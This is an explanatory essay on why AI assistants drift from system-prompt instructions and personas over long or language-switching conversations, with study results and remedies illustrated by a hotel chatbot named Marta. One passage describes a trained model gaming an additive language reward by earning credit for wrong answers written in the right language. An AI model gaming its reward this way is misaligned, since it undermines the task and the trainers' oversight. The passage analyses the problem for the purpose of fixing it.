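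### Fault or adaptation

Some of these differences may be what readers want. Bilingual people also change with the language they use. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of mental-health advice, cites research in which Chinese–English bilinguals held more positive attitudes toward mental health issues when they read about them in English. The usual explanation is that each language brings to mind the norms of the places where people speak it. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* (Dolan, 2026) reports more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic ones in English, which might reflect norms that readers of each language share.

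Resck and colleagues say that adapting to the language is often appropriate when no persona is set. They also warn that training for consistency could impose one culture's answers on everyone. Consistent answers aren't necessarily good, either. Messing found DeepSeek V4 Pro overwhelmingly favorable to China in both Chinese and English, so it might do well on a consistency test.

But language is a poor guide to who the reader is. Resck and colleagues treat Mexico as the typical country for Spanish in their analysis of Llama's layers, but a guest who writes to Marta in Spanish could come from Madrid or Manila. Users may also not know that they would have received a different answer in another language. Anthropic hasn't decided how much of the variation in Claude's values is desirable.

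There is a stronger case for adapting a persona's manner to the language than for adapting its factual claims. A Hindi speaker may reasonably get more encouragement than a Russian speaker, but the language of a question doesn't affect whether a business plan will run out of money or whether a country holds free elections. If the system prompt specifies something, such as Marta's name and her formal address, changing it is a failure of adherence even if some readers would prefer the change.

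Adaptation is also a weaker justification when the language changes partway through a conversation. Almost all of these studies compare separate conversations, which may well have different readers. Marta's guest is the same person at turn 6 as at turn 5, with the same tastes and budget, so if the quiet room at the back was the better choice in English, it is still the better choice in Spanish.

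## How instructions fade over long conversations, and what language adds

Models tend to follow instructions less closely as a conversation goes on, even if it stays in one language. If Marta starts breaking her rules when her guest switches to Spanish at turn 6, the cause could be the change of language, the length of the conversation, or both.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message it had received with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

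In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went by. It also began to behave as the other copy's system prompt required, although it could see only that copy's messages. A model may therefore stop following an instruction partly because it imitates whoever it is talking to. If so, a chatty guest could weaken Marta's formal tone in any language.

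Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. A head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of that attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens, where *s* is the number of tokens in the system prompt:

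share of attention = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

They tracked this share in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. They argue, from a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, that the model's own words stay within a narrow range of vectors, while the user's words come from outside that range and widen it. If so, a message in a new language might cause a larger drop than another message in English, but they did not test that.

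The measurements show that attention and adherence fall together, not that one causes the other. The drift results above also come from a different model than the attention results. Raising attention to the system prompt, which the researchers also tried, tests the cause more directly.

### Fifty turns with newer models

For *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each took part in conversations of 50 turns. The user sets rules in English, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and a judge model checks every reply. A reply passes only if it obeys all the rules in force at that point. These are the average drops in the pass rate between turn 1 and turn 50:

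| Rules from the user | Drop |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start and two more later | 63% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% |

The 63% overstates the fading, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. Even if a model obeyed each rule 85% of the time throughout, independently of the others, its pass rate would fall from 85% to 61% (0.85³) as the number of rules rose from one to three. In the conversations that had three rules throughout, the pass rate still fell by 38%.

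When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, the pass rate returned to about its turn 1 level, even as late as turn 41. A model can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. The age of the instruction seems to matter more, and a system prompt is always the oldest text in the conversation. But after each replacement, the pass rate often fell faster than it had after turn 1, so conversation length may also have some effect.

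Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, losing at most 12% with a single rule or with random changes. With three rules, it lost 25% when they all came at the start and 40% when they came one at a time. Some other models may have no longer had a rule in their input, which is a different problem from breaking a rule that is still there. When a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest text.

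The decline can also appear much sooner. In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), a scripted user adds, changes and withdraws rules over four to eight turns. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 88.7% of the current rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. The eighth-turn figure covers only the longest conversations, and by then the rules have changed more times.

The same model also followed rules that the user had withdrawn, in 11% of the cases Varshney and Yadav could check, so old instructions don't simply disappear. A model can evidently keep track of its instructions and still not obey them. When the researchers trained this one to write out the current rules before replying, it listed them correctly on 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before.

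In both tests, the user gave the rules. Post-training might make rules in a system prompt last longer, but these results can't confirm that.

### Personas that shift with the subject

A persona can also drift, and this seems to depend more on the subject of the conversation than on its length. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions, mostly programming, between people and AI assistants. They copied a session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, so the test didn't affect the session itself. For example, when asked about its favorite programming language, an assistant normally replies that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python.

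A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). For comparison, the same question also followed meaningless filler with the same length and number of turns. In the main test, 23 models from ten organizations each received parts of one 1,242-turn session. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the difference. A shuffled session or an unrelated one had a similar effect, which suggests that real work content in general caused the drop.

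The drift was already present at the first measurement and did not grow afterwards. Most of these tests gave the model only about 30,000 characters of a session, but tests with the full text produced the same pattern.

Drift varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted at all. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 stayed close to zero. The measured drift also depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on the direction.

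Ding and colleagues therefore added a test that needs no judge, in which the model must output one computer command and nothing else. Four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after the real session than after the filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far longer replies. Newer models often had little trouble with strict formats.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared conversations on different subjects. Three open models each had conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The researchers measured how far each model's activations lay from its usual assistant persona, along a direction much like the one Yoo and colleagues compared across languages. The models stayed close to that persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy,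 or philosophical questions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If that is right, a persona can shift suddenly and return just as suddenly when the subject changes, without gradual fading.

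The models kept their default persona when users made practical requests, and most questions to a hotel are practical. But both studies looked only at the default persona, and Lu and colleagues gave the models no system prompt in these conversations. A model might lose a name and role set by a system prompt more easily, or the name and role might keep it from drifting.

### Long conversations in other languages

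Varshney and Yadav report that accuracy fell with each of the three turns in Multi-IF, a multilingual test of instruction following. A more recent test, *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), is closer to Marta's work. In it, a model handles customer service for a shop, an airline or a phone company, and has to follow a written policy and use software tools while it talks to a simulated customer.

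The conversations are in Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino or Mandarin. In one version, the policy, the tools and the customer records stay in English. In another, they are in the customer's language too. The scores are averages over three models:

| | Only the conversation translated | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (62% when all is in English) | 61% | 51% |
| Replies in the right language | 75–82% | 92–98% |
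| Correlation between turn number and wrong-language replies | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Wrong-language replies in later turns | about 12% | about 7% |

Marta's situation resembles the first column, where the instructions are in English and the guest writes in another language. There, the models completed almost as many tasks as in English but often replied in the wrong language. When everything was translated, they used the right language more often but completed fewer tasks. Translating the hotel's system prompt might therefore help Marta stay in Spanish but reduce the number of tasks she completes. Translation errors may explain part of that drop, although native speakers found few serious ones in the samples they checked.

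Wrong-language replies became more common later in the conversation, which would fit the idea that each slip makes another more likely. However, the figures in the table don't fit together well. If 75–82% of replies were in the right language, 18–25% were not, yet the wrong-language share late in the conversation is only about 12%. The direction of the trend is therefore probably more reliable than its size.

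The trend also has other possible explanations. Only long conversations have late turns, and a conversation may run long because the model was struggling from the start. The simulated customer, also a language model, sometimes slipped into the wrong language when only the conversation was translated. A model that followed the customer into English would count as wrong, although a real customer might have welcomed the switch. When everything was translated, the customer used the wrong language in only about 1.5% of turns, so its slips explain much less of the rise in that setting.

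Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that these slips cause the lower task scores. They found that how often a model used the right language explained less than 1% of the variation in how reliably it completed the same task three times. GPT-5-mini's most common mistakes were skipping a required step and breaking a guideline, both of which are failures of adherence. With everything translated, each happened about six times per 100 replies, around 1.3 times as often as in English.

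### Instruction retention in ten languages

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), a benchmark from Nankai University and Alibaba, has the same 354 conversations in ten languages. In 95 of them, the model must still follow an instruction from an earlier turn. The earlier turns are fixed, and the model writes only the final reply, so every model sees the same history. These are the shares of requirements met in those 95 conversations when the user's messages were text:

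| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 88.1% | 88.8% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 86.3% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.6% | 75.9% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| Average of all six models | 81.8% | 80.3% | 78.1% | 74.5% |

The Spanish average is only 1.5 points below the English average, and two of the six models did slightly better in Spanish. The Thai average is 7.3 points below the English one. Each language has 278 requirements, so a gap of one or two points for a single model amounts to only a few answers.

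Some models did much worse when the user's messages were recordings instead of text. Meta's Muse-Spark fell from 86.3% to 66.9% in English and from 81.2% to 36.1% in Japanese. Across all conversation types in the benchmark, replacing only the earlier recordings with the model's own transcripts recovered more of Muse-Spark's loss than replacing only the latest one. The form of earlier turns can therefore affect how well a model answers the latest message, even if their content and number stay the same. A change of language also alters the form of the conversation, though Spanish text is presumably much easier for a model to use than a recording.

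The benchmark scores each conversation only at its end, so it doesn't show when the gap between English and Thai appears. The models might follow instructions less well in Thai from the first turn, or they might start equally well in both languages and decline faster in Thai. Only a faster decline would mean that language speeds up fading. The users also keep to one language throughout, so the results don't show what happens when a conversation changes language.

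### How much of the conversation is the system prompt?

Some languages might speed up fading because they take up more tokens. Words in a less common language tend to split into more pieces, since fewer of them are whole tokens in the model's vocabulary. Suppose that Marta's system prompt has 400 tokens and the conversation so far has 3,000. The system prompt's share of the context, which is all the text the model processes, is:

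400 ÷ (400 + 3,000) ≈ 12%

Now suppose another language needs twice as many tokens to say the same thing. Doubling keeps the arithmetic simple, but the real ratio depends on the language and the model, and is probably well below two for Spanish.

| Conversation | Tokens of talk | System prompt's share |
|---|---|---|
| All in English | 3,000 | 12% |
| First half in English, second half in the other language | 4,500 | 8% |
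| All in the other language | 6,000 | 6% |

Share of context is only a rough stand-in for attention, so the system prompt's influence in the last case isn't necessarily half of what it is in the first. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the system prompt's share would shrink a little with each new token, including the tokens of the model's own reply. In the head that Li and colleagues tracked, attention to the system prompt stayed about level within a reply and dropped between replies. If that pattern holds more widely, the number of turns may matter more than the number of tokens, and a language that needs more tokens per turn would weaken the system prompt less than you would expect from the table.

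The results from SEQUOR also count against a simple link between an instruction's share of the context and how well models follow it. Models followed new rules at turn 41 about as well as at turn 1, even though a 20-token rule added after 10,000 tokens of conversation would make up only 0.2% of the context. And in the study by Ding and colleagues, real sessions changed the persona more than filler with the same number of characters did.

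### Why a drop after a switch is hard to interpret

If adherence in Marta's conversation is lower after she switches languages at turn 6, some of the drop would probably have happened as the conversation got longer, even if she hadn't switched.

Llama 3.1 8B's adherence fell by 23.4 points over seven turns, or about 3.3 points per turn. If the decline was steady, adherence would drop by nearly 7 points between turns 5 and 7 even if the user never changed language. If the user did change language between those turns, a careless researcher could attribute the whole drop to the switch.

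Besides the conversation's length, the content of the messages can change along with the language. Marta's guest switches to Spanish and asks for a discount in the same message, so the request gets harder just as the language changes. Another guest might switch to explain that the trip is for a funeral. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, emotional disclosures moved models away from their usual persona, so that message might change Marta's tone even if it were written in English.

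### An experiment that would separate length from language

To separate the effect of conversation length from that of the language change, a researcher could have the guest switch to Spanish early in some conversations, late in others, and not at all in the rest. Every version would have the same content, and the researcher would score adherence before and after the switch.

A researcher could isolate the effect of the language change by copying a conversation, as Ding and colleagues did. The researcher would make two copies of an English conversation at turn 19, then send the same next message in English in one copy and in Spanish in the other. Because the copies are identical up to that message, neither length nor earlier content can explain a difference between the replies. The researcher would then repeat the test at turn 1.

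The results might look like these invented scores for the share of rules that Marta obeys:

| Turn after copying | Guest continues in English | Guest switches to Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Turn 20 | 0.78 | 0.68 | −0.10 |

In this example, length alone lowers adherence by 0.12, from 0.90 to 0.78. Switching to Spanish lowers it by 0.04 early in the conversation but by 0.10 late. Someone who compared only the English reply at turn 2 with the Spanish reply at turn 20 would find a drop of 0.22 and might attribute all of it to Spanish.

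If the conversations are real ones that nobody can copy, the scores before the switch become essential:

effect of the switch = (after − before, with a switch) − (after − before, without one)

Suppose adherence is 0.80 at turn 19 in both groups. It then falls to 0.68 in the group that switches languages and to 0.78 in the group that doesn't. The effect of the switch is −0.12 − (−0.02), or −0.10. This estimate is valid only if adherence would otherwise have declined at the same rate in both groups, which is doubtful if people tend to switch when a conversation is going badly.

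Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. The researcher would again need conversations held in Spanish from the first turn, to separate the effect of the switch from the effect of Spanish itself. Adding English text until the English version has as many tokens as the Spanish version would test whether token count matters. The guest could also return to English a few turns later. Since a conversation never gets shorter, if adherence recovered at that point, fading with length could not explain the earlier drop.

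The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect the extra damage from a late switch (0.06). If each reply either passes or fails on one rule, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.05 with 1,000 replies in each of the table's four cells. With 200 replies per cell, it is about 0.11, too large to tell the effect from zero. The replies should also come from many different conversations, since replies to the same one are likely to resemble each other.

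The studies described here each cover part of this design. SEQUOR follows adherence over 50 turns, but its rules are all in English. SEATauBench varies the language and records the turn, but the customer is meant to use the same language throughout. XIH-Bench uses different languages for the system prompt and the user's messages, but mostly in single exchanges.

Researchers could adapt existing benchmarks to test a language switch partway through a conversation. The benchmark from Nankai University and Alibaba has matching versions of each conversation in English and Spanish, so they could join the English opening of one to its Spanish ending. Those conversations average only about five user turns, which is too short to test a late switch. SEQUOR's conversations are long enough, and because the user's messages are fixed in advance, a translator could put them into Spanish from any turn onward.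 Researchers would also have to move the rules in both benchmarks into a system prompt, because the hotel needs to know whether Marta keeps rules that the guest never sees.

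## Trials of remedies

A hotel that wants to deploy Marta now can change the prompt, train the model further, or alter how the software picks each token. Researchers have tried all three, but most trials measured only the language of the replies or only adherence to other rules. None had a user change language partway through a conversation.

### Naming the reply language

The cheapest remedy is to name the language in the prompt. In OLA, every model was close to perfect once the prompt said something like "Respond in Korean". A rule for working out the language is much less reliable. Oh and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told models to answer in the matrix language, then added four worked examples in a second version. This is how often each model answered in English when an English sentence contained Korean phrases:

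| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rule almost solved the problem for Gemini but made Qwen, previously the best of the five, wrong most of the time. The examples presumably added more Korean to the prompt, which may have made Qwen less likely to use English.

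The rule "Reply in the guest's language" also requires the model to work out the language. In *GPT-5 ignores explicit language instructions*, a developer reports that a chatbot given a strict version of this rule often answered English messages in German, even when it acknowledged the rule. The chatbot was also searching a website with a lot of German text, which probably contributed.

Another developer, in *Model ignores user language*, stopped leaving the choice of language to the model. A small program detects the language of each message, and the software writes the result into the system prompt, along with the browser and website language settings. The developer reports that the chatbot now answers reliably in the user's language. That is one person's impression, but it fits the OLA results.

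With this method, the language detector's accuracy limits how often the chatbot replies in the right language. If the detector is right 95% of the time and the model uses the named language 99% of the time, about 94% of replies will be in the right language (0.95 × 0.99). Detectors are also least accurate on short messages, which are common in hotel chats. Neither the OLA results nor the developers' reports show whether naming the language affects adherence to other rules.

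### Repeating the rules

Varshney and Yadav tried to stop rules from fading by having Llama 3.1 8B keep a list of them. A system prompt told the model to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. Every result got worse:

| | Ordinary chat | Model writes its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules obeyed | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Conversations with no errors | 27.5% | 8.8% |

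The model's list was correct on 0.3% of turns. The model left rules out, invented others from the content of the task, and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn.

A correct list helped in another test, in which software compiled the list and sent it with every request. On 300 new conversations, the share of current rules obeyed rose from 79.9% to 87.7%, and the share of conversations with no errors rose from 29% to 39%. The model followed withdrawn rules about as often as it did with no list (13.0% of the time). But when the list also named the withdrawn rules, under a do-not-follow heading, the model followed them 38.0% of the time.

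If the hotel drops Marta's three-sentence limit, it should therefore delete the rule rather than add a note that the limit no longer applies. The list adds some tokens to every turn. The evidence for it comes from small models and English formatting rules, such as a fixed number of bullet points, and Varshney and Yadav did not measure the language of the replies.

Ding and colleagues tested a reminder that software inserts only once. Their "anchor" is about 78 tokens and consists of two user messages, each with a scripted reply from the assistant. The first message is a reminder that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. The second is a request for a single computer command with no introduction, and it includes an example.

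After the anchor, nearly all the models Ding and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum for sounding like the usual assistant, and the effect did not measurably fade. However, the first message almost gives away the answers to the test questions, such as one about the model's favorite programming language. On four other format rules, the anchor raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of persona worked just as well. Restating the instructions also raised the persona scores as much as the anchor did. Ding and colleagues conclude that the anchor is a general reset and does not specifically correct drift.

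The Marta persona would need a different anchor, because telling the model that it is an AI assistant might encourage it to introduce itself as "your virtual assistant" and drop the name. Reminding it that it is Marta of the Hotel Alameda would make more sense, but Ding and colleagues tested only the default persona.

### Preference training on mixed messages

Preference training shows a model pairs of replies to the same message and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Oh and colleagues built 1,079 such pairs from messages that mix Korean and English. In each pair, only the preferred reply was in the language that supplied the message's grammar.

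Both replies came from OLMo, the model they were training. When it did not produce a reply in the right language by itself, they told it which language to use and kept that reply as the preferred one. The training then used the original message without the instruction, so the model had to learn to make the same choice unprompted. These are the shares of replies in the right language before and after one pass through the data:

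| Test message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence with Korean phrases | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean sentence with English phrases | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English sentence with Chinese phrases | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese sentence with English phrases | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |

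The paper gives slightly different figures in its text, but the gains are about the same size. The largest gain was on sentences with Chinese phrases, although the training pairs contained no Chinese. OLMo still answered Korean sentences in Korean almost every time, so it had not simply learned to prefer English.

The training is much less effective than naming the language, though. A third of the English sentences with Korean phrases still got an answer in the wrong language, and results for English instructions about Korean texts got worse. Oh and colleagues measured only the language of the replies, so they could not tell whether the training strengthened or weakened adherence to other rules.

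### Rewarding the right language

The training that got Qwen3-4B to reason in the language of a maths problem had two steps. Hongyang Li and colleagues (September 2026) first fine-tuned the model on 43,218 worked solutions in six languages, most of them machine translations from English. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program gives each one a reward. These are averages for the five languages other than English:

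| | Correct answer | Reasoning in the right language | Did not finish | Correct, right language and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Then rewarded for language too | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning fixed the language but lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Fine-tuning on English solutions alone lowered accuracy in English by about as much, so multiple languages don't seem to be the cause. The researchers suspect that any further training on outside solutions overwrites some of what the model had learned about mathematics.

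Fine-tuning also made the model repeat itself endlessly in about a fifth of its non-English solutions. Reinforcement learning stopped this but did not increase the share of solutions that were correct, complete and in the right language.

The design of the language reward mattered. In the first phase, the program added credit for language to credit for a correct answer. Both terms range from 0 to 1:

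reward = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × language

A wrong answer in perfect Spanish therefore earned 0.3. Such answers became common, and wrong answers collected between 44% and 82% of all the reward paid. In the second phase, the program gave credit for language only if the answer was correct:

reward = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × language)

A wrong answer now earned nothing, a correct answer in English earned 0.7, and a correct answer in Spanish earned 1.

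The developer of a hotel's assistant could face the same problem. If the developer simply added a reward for Spanish to a reward for obeying rules, the model could still be rewarded for breaking the rules in excellent Spanish, for example by promising the room at 120 euros. Rewarding Spanish only when the reply obeys the rules would prevent this, though nobody has tested it on a system prompt.

The trained model still usually failed to reason in another language when asked to do so after an English problem. Russian was the exception after fine-tuning, when the model used it 94.2% of the time, but the reward for language reduced that to 9.2%. A model's score for using the right language can therefore rise while it follows explicit language instructions less often.

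### Training a model to keep up with its rules

Varshney and Yadav's self-training made Llama follow withdrawn rules more often, probably because they trained it only on good replies and gave it no examples of what to avoid.

Varshney and Yadav therefore added preference training on 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, the rejected reply followed a withdrawn rule and the preferred reply followed only current rules. As a compromise, they also tried averaging the model's original and fully trained weights.

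| | Original | After self-training | After preference training | Halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules obeyed | 79.9% | 85.3% | 83.4% | 88.5% |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 13.0% | 24.6% | 9.4% | 15.2% |
| Conversations with no errors | 29.0% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| General test of single instructions (IFEval) | 72.5% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 70.6% |

The preference training worked, but the model became worse at following instructions generally. The halfway model avoided most of that decline and made the fewest errors overall, but it lost the improvement on withdrawn rules. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of the pairs, the training had no effect, so the improvement came from the preferences and not from extra training.

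Marta's rules stay the same throughout a conversation, so the first row matters most to the hotel. On that measure, the original model scored 87.7% when given a correct list of rules each turn. That is higher than the fully trained model's score and nearly equal to the halfway model's, and the hotel would not have to train anything.

### Making the wrong language less likely

Other remedies leave the model unchanged and act just before the software draws a token. The simplest is to lower the temperature, but this can't help when a word in the wrong language is already the most likely choice, as it was at more than half of the risky points in Qwen3-8B's replies.

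Li, Xu and Xie instead adjust the scores by language. Their software sorts the vocabulary into tokens of the desired language, tokens of other languages, and neutral tokens such as digits. After the first five tokens of a reply, it multiplies the scores of the first group by 1.1 and those of the second by 0.9. Suppose an English token has a score of 20 and a Chinese one has 19:

| | English | Chinese | Chance of English |
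|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 19 | 73% |
| After | 18 | 20.9 | 5% |

English remains possible, which matters for names and technical terms. (Multiplying would have the opposite effect on a negative score, but the most likely tokens normally have positive ones.)

One trial used Llama 3 8B with Chinese questions, English retrieved passages, and a prompt that already told the model to answer in Chinese. The software raised the share of replies in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%, and a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.182 to 0.306. Translating the original replies raised that score only to 0.263, so the software seems to have improved the answers as well as their language.

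Banning other languages completely was worse. It cut the average reasoning length from 104 tokens to 39, and the overlap score fell to 0.155. A hotel assistant under such a ban might be unable to write "Wi-Fi" in a Chinese reply.

### The language confusion gate

The adjustment above needs someone to specify the desired language in advance. The language confusion gate from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba estimates from the context which kinds of text could come next. It is a small neural network that runs alongside the model, and it divides the vocabulary into four families: Chinese and Japanese, the Latin alphabet, symbols, and all other scripts. At each token, it works as follows:

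1. The model computes its final vector and a probability for every token, as usual.
2. The gate takes the same vector and predicts which families could reasonably come next.
3. The software checks whether any token it might draw belongs to a family that the gate has ruled out.
4. If so, it sets the probability of those tokens to zero. Otherwise it changes nothing.
5. The software draws a token from those that remain.

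In one example, a model is partway through writing "Please treat the site with respect" in Thai, and two Chinese characters have a combined 27% probability of coming next. The gate allows only the family that includes Thai, so the software can't select either character.

Three exceptions limit the damage if the gate is wrong. The software never blocks symbols or the family of other scripts, it always allows the family of the previous token, and it ignores the gate if none of the model's most likely tokens fit the prediction.

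Zhang and colleagues trained the gate without human labels. They ran the model on about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages and recorded the families of its most likely next tokens. They first corrected the scores for the length of each token's embedding, so that the gate would not learn the model's bias towards common scripts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They reported that the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with a stray Chinese or Japanese character fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's translations with stray Latin letters fell less, from 8.4% to 2.9%. Translation quality stayed the same or improved slightly, and each token took only about 0.4% longer. The Qwen team now uses the gate in its production system.

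Where people had confirmed that an English word belonged in the text, the gate allowed English 86.7% of the time, so it would have blocked roughly one legitimate English word in eight.

The gate doesn't help with Marta's main problem, because English and Spanish belong to the same family. If she answers a Spanish question with "Good afternoon", the gate lets every token through. It also wouldn't have caught the Thai greetings in Claude's English replies in 2025, because the software never blocks Thai's family. Because the gate acts only on scripts, it can't stop Marta from promising a price, whatever language she uses.

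### Switching off neurons

Nie and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons in Llama 3 8B that they had linked to slips into English by comparing the model with its multilingual version. Across 14 languages, the average share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%. The share rose from 77.2% to 92.2% for Spanish, but only from 23.5% to 40.3% for Korean.

The choice of neurons mattered, since switching off the 100 that appeared most often among the important neurons had almost no effect. The final choice also worked on questions from a different source, raising the share of lines in the right language from 39.9% to 74.3%. On other tasks, accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and barely changed on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

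Nie and colleagues describe the result as on par with multilingual training for most languages. Their figures don't really support this, since the multilingually trained model got about 98% of lines right. They also needed that model to find the neurons, and anyone who has it could use it instead. The edited model did avoid one of the multilingually trained model's faults, putting stray formatting code in some replies.

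### Spoken messages

If a guest speaks to Marta, software first turns the recording into text. A mistake there can change the message's language before the chatbot sees it. In *Are you speaking my languages?*, Kim, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared three remedies for this at Google DeepMind, using a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

The first remedy adds a hint about the language to the prompt. The second fine-tunes the model on recordings with such hints, some of them wrong on purpose. The third trains the model to name the language it hears before transcribing. A transcript fails if it contains even one character that doesn't belong to the spoken language, although English letters always pass. These are the failure rates for Korean recordings:

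| Hint in the prompt | Hint only | Fine-tuning | Naming the language first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Korean and Japanese | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| None | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Japanese only | 3.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

A correct hint worked well without training, and training helped mainly when the hint was wrong. The clearest case was Japanese recordings with a Korean hint, where 40.8% of transcripts failed with the hint alone, 14.2% after fine-tuning and 15.5% when the model named the language first.

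Both kinds of training worsened results when the prompt gave no hint. The worst case was Hindi, where the word error rate rose from 11.4% to 29.1% in the model that named the language first. Kim and colleagues think the model had partly lost the ability to work without a hint, because few of its training examples lacked one.

Naming the language first worked better here than in OLA, where telling models to choose a language before answering often worsened results. The speech model had been trained on the correct choice, while OLA's models were only told to make one. The tasks also differ, since a recording contains direct evidence of the language being spoken, but a written message doesn't always show which language the person wants the reply in.

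### When a remedy overrides the user

A remedy can also improve adherence to the system prompt but leave the user worse off than no remedy would. If the hotel's software detects English in the guest's first message and adds "Reply in English" to the system prompt, Marta will probably still answer in English after the guest switches to Spanish at turn 6.

The AI companies' published rules wouldn't prevent this. OpenAI has ranked the developer's message above the user's since *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and Anthropic lets an operator fix the reply language. A language named in the system prompt is therefore binding, whether the hotel chose it or a program guessed it from one message.

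Detecting the language again at every turn solves the problem at turn 6 but creates others. A guest who answers a Spanish question with "OK" hasn't switched to English. If a Spanish-speaking guest pastes in a long English email and asks for a summary in Spanish, the message is mostly English, and a simple detector would choose the wrong language. Browser settings are also unreliable when a guest is using a borrowed phone.

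The other remedies carry this risk to different degrees. Li, Xu and Xie's adjustment pushes the reply towards the language the developer selects, so a wrong selection would push it away from the one the user wants. The gate uses the current context and can adapt when the user switches languages, as long as the model detects the change. Preference training doesn't fix a language in advance either, but it may teach the model a general rule that fails in some situations, as it did with English instructions about Korean texts.

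Softer wording can reduce the harm from a wrong language hint. Kim and colleagues compared several prompts on recordings of single English words. When the hint was wrong, a direct order to transcribe in the hinted language led to failures in 22.5% of transcripts, compared with 2.0% for a prompt that said the speech might mix the hinted language with others. When the hint was correct, the softer prompt did only slightly worse than the order, with a failure rate of 2.3% against 1.7%.

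No comparable test exists for written replies. Such a test would need conversations where the user switches language on purpose as well as ones where the model tends to switch by mistake. If it had only the latter, a system that never changes language would get a perfect score, even though it would fail whenever a user switched on purpose.

### Marta's prompt, revised

These results suggest a new version of the hotel's system prompt. It stays in English and keeps the short, direct commands because the earlier experiments gave the hotel little reason to change either.

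> You are Marta, the assistant of the Hotel Alameda. Keep the name Marta in every language.
>
> The guest's latest message appears to be in **Spanish**. Reply in **Spanish**. If the guest asks for a reply or a text in another language, use that language.
>
> Use at most three sentences. Address the guest formally (in Spanish, use *usted*). Never promise a price. If the guest asks for one, say that the reservations desk will confirm it.

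Before each reply, the hotel's software fills in the language in bold. If the latest message is too short to identify, the software keeps the previous language. It also adds a reminder after the guest's message, labeled as coming from the hotel:

> You are Marta. Use at most three sentences, address the guest formally and never promise a price.

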